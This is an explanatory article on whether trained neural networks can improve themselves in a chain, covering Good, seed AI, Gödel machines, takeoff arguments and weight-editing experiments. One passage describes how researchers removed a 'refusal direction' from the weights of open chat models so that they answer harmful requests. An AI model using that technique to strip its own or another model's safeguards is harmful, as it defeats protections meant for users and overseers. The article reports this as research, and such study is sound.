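# Recursive self-improvement in neural networks: can a trained model be made better in a chain without retraining on more data?

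## What it would mean for a neural network to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Hall (2007) notes in *Self-improving AI* that self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. He adds that after half a century of failed attempts, the hope of a system that improves itself indefinitely had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy".

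Large language models have revived the hope of recursive self-improvement, because they write program code well enough to help build their successors. But these models are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers learned in training rather than written by a person. Der Spiegel (2026) observes that AI models have so far improved only with external input such as training data. The question of whether a network could repeatedly improve itself without more such input can be read in several ways, which have different answers.

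### From Good's argument to the seed AI

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The argument also needs what the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems the improved machine can design. Without it, each generation might improve on the last by a smaller and smaller margin.

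None of this requires a machine to edit itself. Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), proposed to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, "teach it its own construction" and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is closer to today's systems than much of what came later.

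The idea of a program rewriting itself comes more from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI who popularised the term RSI. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI* (1999), he described a "seed AI" as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is weakly self-improving because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the work stay roughly constant. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements also raise the intelligence of whatever is making them. He did not expect this to be easy, and thought a young seed AI would work on small parts of itself, using clear performance measures that its programmers supplied.

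Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, then succeeded without the understanding of intelligence that a seed AI seemed to require. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, colleagues of Yudkowsky, concede that his best guess had been something small, clean and well understood compared with the "large opaque artifacts" of deep learning. They maintain that seed AI was only ever one route to the conclusion that mattered, which was that a sufficiently capable AI would quickly become far more capable than humans. A commenter under their essay disputes this history, pointing out that Yudkowsky's institute had intended to build a seed AI. Either way, the route Yudkowsky described depended on readable code, which a trained network does not consist of.

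### How developers train a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of numbers, called matrices, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The entries in the matrices are the weights, and they determine what the network computes. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token and does not change the weights. To produce a paragraph, a program repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

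Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, developers give the network enormous amounts of mostly human-written text and score its prediction of each next token. The usual error is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Gradient descent computes, for every weight w, how the error would respond to a slight change in that weight, and then shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

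w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. If the update raises the right token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12, the error drops from 2.30 to 2.12. Pre-training repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the kind behind many recent gains in mathematics and coding. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. The weights are still updated by gradient descent, but the training signal now comes from an automatic checker instead of human text.

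Researchers call the resulting weights opaque because nobody has a full account of what each number contributes, even though anyone who has the file can list every number and follow every multiplication. A line of program code usually has one job, and often a name and a comment from its author, whereas a weight takes part in processing almost any input, together with billions of others. Gradient descent sets each weight to reduce the error and leaves no record of why that value works. Good partly foresaw this in a note to his 1962 essay. He suggested that people would credit a machine with a "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected reinforcement to produce such cases. Opacity is also the basis of an argument that a trained network cannot usefully rewrite itself.

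### What a system could change, and how long a round takes

Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. The weights are one candidate. Others are the scaffold (the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory), the data and code that produced the weights, the architecture (the arrangement of the layers), and the chips that everything runs on. The times and costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary widely with the size of the model.

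| What changes | What one round involves | Rough time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Edit the program, rerun some test tasks | Minutes to hours | A few dollars to thousands |
| Weights, by direct edit | Compute a change, write it into the matrices, test the result | Seconds to write, minutes to hours to find and test | A few dollars to hundreds |
| Weights, by further training | Prepare examples, run gradient descent on an existing model | Hours for a small model, weeks for a large one | Tens of dollars to millions |
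| Training data | Generate or filter data, then train on it | Days to weeks, plus the training run | Thousands of dollars to millions, plus the run |
| Training code and architecture | Edit code, try it on small models, then train a large one | Hours to days for a trial, months for the full run | Thousands of dollars for a trial, hundreds of millions for a leading model |
| Chips | Design, manufacture and install new hardware | Years | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a design, tens of billions for a new factory |

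An AI system might write a better training program in an afternoon, but the program would benefit only a newly trained network, not the one that wrote it, and training that network takes months and is expensive. Scaffold edits and direct weight edits avoid that wait, which is a large part of their appeal. Yudkowsky (2013) drew a similar distinction between software and hardware in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writing that an AI that rewrites its own software can reinvest its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first".

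### Three meanings of "without retraining on more data"

Sometimes the phrase means that no gradient descent takes place. Instead, a person or a program either edits the network's weights directly or leaves them unchanged and rewrites the scaffold.

Others use it to mean that the system receives no new human-made data. Gradient descent continues, but on material the system produced. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess by training on games against itself. It still relied on an external check, since the rules of chess determined who had won each game.

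The strictest definition of self-improvement also excludes any outside check. An outside check is any signal from beyond the model that determines which changes are kept, such as reference answers, a program that runs code, or a person. Without one, the model's own judgement, errors included, is the only basis for keeping a change.

The distinction matters most for weight edits, because an edit made without gradient descent can still depend on data. Suppose a researcher generates 1,024 random edits, scores each edited network on an exam with known answers and keeps the best. Selecting that network carries up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information from the answer key into the weights. A hundred such rounds could carry up to 1,000 bits. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complain that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate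 fundamentally different ambitions. Salvaggio quotes their blunter statement that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment."

### A chain and three tests for it

A chain is a series of changes to a system in which each change starts from the result of the one before. Ten edits to ten copies of the original network are ten separate experiments, not a chain. Revising one answer over ten drafts isn't a chain either, because the network stays the same. Similarly, the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that an agent that edits code and reruns a test begins its next task as the same agent.

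Three tests apply to a chain:

1. Gain: the changed system does better on held-out problems, which the experimenters use only for the final measurement and never to find or choose a change.
2. Accumulation: the gains add up over rounds, instead of stopping after one or undoing each other.
3. Recursion: the changed system is a better improver. If the old and new versions each get the same system to work on and the same budget, the new one finds the larger improvement.

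In the preprint *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, which has not passed peer review, Wu and colleagues (2026) use similar criteria: whether the system gets better at tasks, whether it keeps its existing capabilities, and whether the update procedure itself improves. They stress that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

A compiler can pass the first test and fail the third. It translates source code into instructions that a computer can run, and it is itself a program with source code. Suppose its programmers add a way of producing faster instructions and build the new version with their old compiler. The new version can produce faster instructions but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler translated it. The programmers then use it to compile its own source. The resulting compiler does the same job in, say, 40 seconds instead of 60, on programs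 it has never compiled before. This gain is real, but compiling the source once more yields the same program, so nothing accumulates. Recursion fails too, because the faster compiler applies only the optimisations that its programmers wrote. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) calls this a "very limited one step self-improvement". In 2002, Yudkowsky would not count an optimising compiler's work as self-improvement at all.

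A neural network could stop at the same place. A model that scores better in mathematics is not necessarily better at finding the next change to its weights, so an experiment that reports only those scores does not show whether the improvement is recursive.

### Loose and strict definitions, and takeoff speed

Public arguments about whether RSI has already begun often depend on how the term is defined. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified how people use it. They write that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. On the loose definition, which they attribute to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong, any such feedback is enough. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough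 to cause super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous development, where an AI system designs and builds its successor.

Even these camps do not use the term consistently. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Clark elsewhere distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, which involves the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely compounds. On the loose definition, a coding assistant that saves an engineer an hour is already part of RSI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that if contributing to its own improvement is enough, almost any technology in human history qualifies. They therefore set the term aside and ask whether AI can achieve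 "self-sustaining acceleration", speeding up its own progress while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), stay fixed.

A system can pass the recursion test without producing an intelligence explosion. Each version may be better at making improvements than the last, but the easy improvements are made first. If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20. If every round adds 10, progress is steady. Progress accelerates only if the gains grow, for example to 15 and then 22.5. Good did not address this when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even complete automation of AI research need not produce an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

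Takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it, depends on this. Cunningham's survey includes a test that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year; otherwise it is fast. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 15 years, so even a slow takeoff would mean much faster growth than that.

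Yudkowsky framed the same question in 2013 using k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. He sketched a case for each regime. In the pessimistic one, returns on work are logarithmic, so 1,000 units of effort yield ln 1,000 ≈ 6.908. Adding that yield to the original effort raises the next yield to only 6.915, and the round after that adds less than 0.00001. In the explosive one, each gain an AI finds is large enough to let it find the next.

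He denied that he was arguing from the analogy, but the physics shows that the speed of growth depends on the length of a round as well as on k. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge with a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. In AI, a loop that works by editing the scaffold might complete many rounds a day, while one that has to wait for new chips completes one round in several years.

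## The argument that a trained network cannot usefully rewrite itself

Sceptics of recursive self-improvement argue that the idea suits hand-written programs but not trained networks. An automatic search finds a network's weights, so nobody designed them, and they do not divide into parts with separate jobs. A trained network therefore could not read its own weights, find a flaw and repair it, the way a seed AI would with its source code. It could still help people train a better successor, but that takes a lot of time and money. The sceptics conclude that a sudden takeoff is less likely than Yudkowsky thought.

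### Weights as compiled code

The argument assumes that nobody designed the weights, which few people dispute, and, more importantly, that the weights are not modular. Programmers usually keep a program's instructions separate from its data, so they can rewrite a sorting routine without knowing what it will sort. Gradient descent does not separate the two. A matrix that helps a language model add numbers may also hold some of its French vocabulary, and an edit meant for one can damage the other.

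A common reply is that a network's source code is its scaffold and the code that defines the architecture, collects the data and runs the training. On this view, the weights correspond to compiled code, which programmers rarely edit by hand. An AI that could not understand its own weights could still rewrite its source code.

The analogy between compiling and training is limited because compiling a program usually takes minutes, whereas retraining a leading model takes months. Source code also determines what a program does, but training code determines little without the data, which supplies most of the network's knowledge.

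Weights that come from a program also look different from trained ones. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads or writes a network's weights to meet a goal stated in words. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examines 21 networks written this way for language tasks, in which 99% of the parameters are exactly zero and 95% of the rest are small integers or powers of two. Ordinary training leaves very few weights at such round values. A model that can express a program as weights may therefore be unable to revise the weights that training produced.

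### Predicting what an edit will do

The sceptics' case depends most on the claim that no system could look at a network's weights and work out a repair. Defenders of self-improvement point to AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind that learned to predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence without simulating the physics of folding. A model might likewise learn to predict how a weight edit changes a network's behaviour, even if no one has a theory of what each weight does.

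AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured. A weight-editing model would likewise need a large set of edits with measured effects, and each measurement requires running an edited network. These measurements could be made just once if the model's predictions then held for networks it was not trained on. The predictions would have to hold for new networks in a chain, because every round changes the network.

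The sceptics have a stronger objection, which is that a useful weight change carries information that an editor can get only by running the network on examples and scoring the results. The gradient for a language model's last layer shows why this is plausible. Let h be the list of numbers entering that layer, p the probabilities that come out, and y the correct answer, written as 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. The gradient for the layer's matrix W is then

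∂L/∂W = (p − y) hᵀ

The weights and the input text determine p and h, but not y. Suppose a network gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the first token is correct, p − y is (−0.5, 0.5), and if the second is correct, it is (0.5, −0.5). The useful edits are opposites, but the weights are the same in both cases, so inspecting the weights cannot reveal which edit to make.

This shows that an editor needs information about the goal, but written rules can supply that information instead of scored runs. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, language models were given the mechanics of unpublished games and wrote networks that could play new levels. These networks generalised better than networks of the same design that learned from the levels the language models had been shown. An editor could also use information it already has. For example, a model that can correctly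 name the capital of Australia has the information needed to choose which answer to strengthen.

Some improvements need no information about the goal. If two units in a layer have identical incoming weights, they always produce the same number. An editor can delete one and add its outgoing weights to the other's, which slightly reduces the computation needed to run the network without changing any of its outputs.

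The objection is much stronger for abilities whose rules nobody can write down, such as judging which research idea is worth pursuing. To improve these, an editor probably needs to see scored attempts.

### Feedback without gradient descent

Even where an editor needs feedback, it does not need gradient descent. An experimenter can shift the weights w a small distance σ in some direction v, score the network, shift them the same distance the other way and score it again. The quantity

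[L(w + σv) − L(w − σv)] / 2σ

approximates the slope of the error L in that direction, and it takes nothing but forward passes. A cruder method is to try an edit and keep it if the score goes up.

Searching without gradients is inefficient because two evaluations give the slope in only one direction, whereas gradient descent obtains the slope for every weight with roughly three times the computation of a forward pass. In a network with n weights, a random direction captures on average 1/n of the gradient's squared length, which for a billion weights is one billionth. The search is therefore practical only if something narrows the choice of directions. An editor that could identify 100 promising directions would need 200 evaluations to measure the slope along all of them. Partial understanding of the weights could therefore be valuable, even if it were never enough to design an edit outright.

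### A network that changes its own weights

A network can in principle operate on its own weights, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, showed. He designed a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and feeds its activity back into itself. Every connection has a binary address, so 20 units are enough to pick out any one of a million connections. One group of units selects a weight to read, and its value arrives as an input at the next step. Another group selects a weight to change, and a further unit sets the size of the change, Δ:

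w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(d²)

Here d is the distance between a connection's address and the address the network has selected. The function g equals 1 when d is zero and is close to 0 otherwise, so only the selected weight changes. The network receives its errors through other inputs. It can also select the connections that do the selecting, so it can change how it changes itself.

None of this requires a person to be able to interpret the weights. Within its limits of time and storage, the network could apply any computable rule for turning weights and errors into weight changes, including rules very different from gradient descent. But ordinary gradient descent still has to find initial weights that contain a good rule, using a fixed measure of error. Schmidhuber accepted that "there is no way of making everything adaptive", because something has to favour the rules that produce good results.

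The changes also do not compound, because after each training sequence the procedure discards the weights the network has given itself and adjusts only the initial ones. Schmidhuber suggested keeping the final weights whenever they beat the best so far, which would make a chain of improvements, but he reported no experiments. He also expected training to get stuck easily. The procedure's storage needs grow with the square of the number of connections, so a network with a billion connections would need to store on the order of 10¹⁸ numbers.

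### Proving that a change will help

A system that can change itself also needs a way to test which changes are improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described the strictest test, in which a program called a Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment (as probabilities, if necessary), and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites together with proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

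u(rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is)

The right-hand side covers everything the unchanged program might do later, including finding a better rewrite. A proof therefore shows that switching now beats searching further. It also accounts for any later rewrites the new program might make, since these affect its total reward. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher, so the machine could in principle become better at improving itself.

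Schmidhuber acknowledged that his Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Its axioms may be too weak, or the proof may take too long to find. Some proofs should be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine is worth the brief effort of changing it. But the machine's initial searcher works through proof-generating programs and gives the shorter ones more time. It can take about K^l times as long as the best of these programs, where K is the number of possible instructions and l is the program's length. With 10 possible instructions and a program 50 instructions long, it could take about 10⁵⁰ times as long. The machine could later replace this searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow one had proved that the replacement was worthwhile.

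Proving that an edit improves a large network is difficult. Whether an edit makes a model better at mathematics depends on which problems people will give it, and nobody has axioms for predicting those. Even statements about the network alone can be very hard to prove. In a simple network where each unit is either on or off, 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and a large language model has millions of units. Proofs are feasible for special cases such as merging two identical units, but these edits mostly save computation and do not add new abilities.

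### Tests instead of proofs

Schmidhuber wanted proofs partly because they might be quicker than tests. A machine with only one life cannot try out a lifelong strategy and then start again. But an experimenter can copy a trained network, edit the copy and run both versions on the same problems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that rewrites its own program code, and it therefore uses experiments instead of the "impractical" proof.

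However, tests can be wrong, and a long chain gives them many chances to make an error. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated a system that repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical program. When the system checked each change on only eight sampled tasks before adopting it, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement within the first 40 rounds. This figure is for one of two accuracy settings.

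Their remedy is to confirm each candidate on fresh examples and to demand stronger evidence as the attempts mount up. Attempt number k may use only δ/[k(k+1)] of a total error allowance δ. These shares never add up to more than δ, so with δ = 0.05 the probability of ever adopting a non-improvement stays at or below 5%, however long the chain. For one simple test, the number of examples that is sure to suffice is

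n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where μ is the true gain, α is the allowance for this attempt and β is the acceptable risk of missing the gain. On the first attempt, with β = 0.2, a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 2,000 examples and a gain of 1 point about 200,000. More efficient tests may need fewer, but if the gains shrink from round to round, confirming them becomes expensive quickly.

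The method does not guarantee that the system will find any improvements. It also requires an evaluator that the system cannot alter, which the original Gödel machine did not have. As Wu and colleagues point out, evidence that one trained model is better than another does not show that the procedure that produced it is better in general.

### Successors, tools and takeoff

If a network cannot repair its own weights, sceptics expect progress to come from successors, each requiring the time and expense of a full training run. But a system can also improve by building tools. People are poor at working out by hand whether a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true together. With the same brains, they now solve many cases with thousands of conditions by writing solver programs, even though every known method is extremely slow in the worst case. A language model can also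 write tools, and a scaffold can store them for later use. Engineers, or the model itself, can also make the same network run with fewer computing resources, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits.

So training successors is not the only route left. Sceptics can still argue that such gains run out quickly if the network that writes the tools doesn't change.

The final step, from costly successors to a slower takeoff, also depends on the size of the gains. Even if each round takes six months, a few rounds could be enough if each successor is far better at AI research than the last. Soares and Bensinger, who stand by the argument for RSI, think it plausible that the first AI systems capable of general reasoning could get a large boost from working on their own architecture. But they concede that an AI with a messy enough mind might be able to kill everyone before it understood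 its own workings. In that case, opacity would delay self-improvement without making AI much safer.

### Predictions on which the two sides differ

The two sides expect different results from experiments that researchers can run:

| Experiment | If the sceptics are right | If their critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| A model proposes edits to an unfamiliar network without running it | The edits do no better than random ones of the same size | They do clearly better than random |
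| A model may also score a limited number of edits | Each gain costs more compute than ordinary training would | Gains cost less, and become cheaper as the model learns from editing other networks |
| Each edit starts from the previous result | Gains on held-out problems soon stop, or other abilities suffer | Gains keep adding up |
| The edited model becomes the next editor | It finds no larger improvements than the original did | It finds larger ones on the same budget |
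| A model rewrites scaffolds and training code, but no weights | Gains run out until a successor is ready | Gains continue between training runs |

A higher score after an edit does not alone settle the first of these. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that such an edit may come from search rather than understanding. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for weight-space programming, therefore limits compute and edit size, and isolates the environment in which models work, to prevent brute-force trial and error.

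Testing for recursion requires a different control. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes one for systems that rewrite program code. One version of the system can rewrite the component that proposes changes, while another keeps the original component for the whole run. If both versions improve equally, the gains come from ordinary optimisation, and the component has not become any better at proposing changes. The same comparison would work for weights. In one chain the original model would make every edit, and in the other each newly edited model would make the next edit.

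## Experiments in which researchers change trained weights without retraining

Researchers were editing the weights of trained networks before language models could try it, and their results help test the sceptics' claim that nobody can usefully repair opaque weights. Many of these edits raise scores, but a higher score does not always mean a new ability. If the unedited network already gives the right answer in another format, or in a few of many attempts, the edit has only brought out an ability the network learned in training.

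### Removing a direction from a layer

A layer's matrix W turns a list of numbers x into a new list, Wx. Suppose a researcher finds that one direction in the output tends to accompany mistakes. If u is a column of numbers that points in this direction and has length 1, the researcher can weaken it with

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

The row uᵀW gives how strongly each input number affects the output along u, and α sets how much of that effect to remove. Researchers call this a rank-one edit because uuᵀW is the product of one column, u, and one row, uᵀW.

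Take a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then uᵀW = (0.6·2 + 0.8·1, 0.6·1 + 0.8·3) = (2, 3). The rows of uuᵀW are 0.6·(2, 3) = (1.2, 1.8) and 0.8·(2, 3) = (1.6, 2.4). Subtracting all of it or half of it gives the following results:

| | Original W | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix | (2, 1) and (1, 3) | (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6) | (1.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 1.8) |
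| Push along u | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 1.5) |
| Output for x = (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Output for x = (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 2) |

With α = 1, every output is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), so it has no component along u. The output for (1, 1), originally 5u, becomes zero. The output for (2, 2) is also zero, so later layers cannot use this layer's output to tell the two inputs apart. With α = 0.5, the component along u is halved. Repeating the edit achieves little. A second removal with α = 1 changes nothing, and a second with α = 0.5 leaves a quarter of the original component.

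Andy Arditi and colleagues used this formula in 2024 to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. For u, they took the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless instructions. Removing that one direction throughout the network worked in 13 openly available models with up to 72 billion weights. The models could already write the answers, and the edit removed what made them refuse. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave the formula to a language model as a tool. There, u was typically computed from the difference between a layer's activity on wrong and on right answers, which requires a set of problems with known answers.

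Rank reduction removes many directions at once. Any matrix equals a sum of rank-one terms, W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. Removing the direction u₂ with α = 1 deletes only the second term. In 2023, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which keeps only the largest terms of a chosen matrix. They tried many layers and cut-offs and used labelled questions to pick the best combination. This raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from 13.1% to 24.0% on a set of factual questions.

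When the researchers ran the model with only the smaller terms, it often answered with a common word or a wrong answer of the right type. The network had contained the correct fact, but the small terms were overriding it. In 2025, some of the same researchers reported that a single gradient computation on 100 examples could identify promising matrices, so the search needs much less computation. But a matrix has a limited number of terms, and deleting them cannot add a fact that the network never learned.

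### Rewriting a stored fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues presented ROME (rank-one model editing), a method for replacing a fact in a trained model. It can make a model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. To locate a fact, they disrupted the model's representation of the subject until the model gave a wrong answer. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The results suggested that the fact was stored in the middle layers.

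ROME treats one matrix in such a layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k that represents the subject goes in (the key), and a list that represents what the model knows about it comes out (the value). To make the key k\* return a new value v\*, the method sets

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to disturb those keys as little as possible. The output for another key k moves by (v\* − Wk\*) times the ratio

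k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

which is zero only if the two keys do not overlap by this measure.

One edit requires a sample of text, a statement of the new fact, and some gradient descent, which adjusts a value v\* rather than the weights until the model gives the new answer. In tests on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the new answer became more probable than the old one for nearly every edited sentence and for about 96% of paraphrases.

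The same group's MEMIT, also from 2022, spreads edits over several layers. It wrote up to 10,000 facts into GPT-J, but in one joint calculation rather than a chain. When Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT edits one after another, the models gradually lost earlier edits and became worse at other tasks, then deteriorated abruptly. The formula helps explain this. If keys are lists of d numbers, at most d of them can avoid overlapping altogether, so new edits in a long chain inevitably disturb old ones.

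AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, restricts each edit to directions that leave a sample of existing knowledge unchanged, and its developers reported good results after a few thousand successive edits. But when Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) asked edited models to write out their answers without help, the success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Damage accumulated with successive edits, and the methods they tested failed badly within 1,000 edits. These results support the sceptics' point about modularity.

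### Adding and merging networks

Researchers can also take the change from a network that someone has already trained further. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues described this as task arithmetic in 2022. They subtract the original weights from the further-trained ones, which gives a task vector τ, and then compute

w′ = w + λτ

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" (Ilharco et al., 2022) defines a task vector, τ, as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding λτ to the original weights adds the task if λ is positive and suppresses it if λ is negative. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. Adding the vectors for eight image-recognition tasks produced one network that kept, on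 average, about 91% of the accuracy of eight specialised ones.

The arithmetic takes seconds and needs no data except some test problems for choosing λ, but it relies on earlier training, which used data and gradient descent. Chaining merges does not remove this dependence. If someone has three task vectors and keeps merging the results with each other, every network in the chain still has the form w + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃, so a single merge with the right three values of λ could have produced it.

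Finding good numbers is harder, particularly if every layer gets its own. Takuya Akiba and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly tried settings for the merge, scored the resulting networks and sampled new settings near the better ones. They combined a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics, using about a thousand translated problems to score the candidates. The three parent models solved 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% of a separate set of Japanese mathematics problems, while the merged network solved 52.0%. Letting the search also rearrange layers raised this to 55.2%. However, the parents had between them already learned both the Japanese and the mathematics.

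Such successes may depend on choosing good parent models. In a 2025 comparison of six merging methods on large language models, Oğuz Kağan Hitit and colleagues found that only plain task arithmetic reliably improved the models. The more elaborate methods usually made them worse.

### Searching with random changes

Evolution strategies require neither a diagnosis nor a related network, only a way of scoring outputs. A program makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise εₙ to the weights of each and scores them all. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that did well:

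w ← w + η · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

Here η is a step size and Zₙ is the score of copy n, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Repeating the step makes a chain that requires only forward passes and scores.

Earlier uses of evolution strategies on networks with a few million weights had often taken 10,000 copies per step. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 copies on models with up to 8 billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that makes a target from given numbers. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion weights, rose from 10.0% to 60.5%. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average of a group, reached at most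 32.5%.

A later paper, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), did not reproduce this advantage. Evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it. The results of the two studies may differ because of the GRPO implementation, the settings or the evaluation. More seriously, the models lost other abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) links this loss, observed in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, to updates larger than GRPO's and spread over more of the weights. Evolution strategies can therefore keep improving a network on the scored task while it gets worse at others, much as it does after many fact edits.

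It is surprising that 30 random directions are enough, since each one captures so little of the gradient in a large network. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, offer part of an explanation. They added random noise to every weight of trained models, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and measured

δ(m) = P[s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m]

One measure is the probability that adding random noise to a trained model's weights raises its score by at least a set margin. In models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, this probability rose steadily with size. Gan and Isola suggest that only a few directions matter for any one task, and that many different combinations of weight changes move a network along them. The improved copies were mostly specialists, and the noise that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

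They turned this into a method without any chain. It generates, for example, 5,000 random copies, keeps the 50 that do best on some training problems and chooses each answer by a vote among those 50. For the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat evolution strategies and reinforcement learning. But the vote accounts for much of that result, because the networks trained by reinforcement learning gave only one answer each in the main comparison. With a vote over 50 attempts, they reached about 79% on Countdown, while a run of the random method with 2,000 copies of the same model reached 70%.

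Some of the gain also came from formatting alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the score of a model with 3 billion weights to 86.7%. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 points of the gain came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

A much smaller experiment by the same researchers shows where the improved copies come from. They trained simple networks to continue curves, then added noise to their weights. Noisy copies of a network trained on many kinds of curve continued a test line in many different ways, some of them better than the original. Copies of an untrained network were not useful, and a network trained only on straight lines was already so good at them that noise could not help. The method also failed on untrained language models, and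 in language models its gains levelled off as the number of copies grew.

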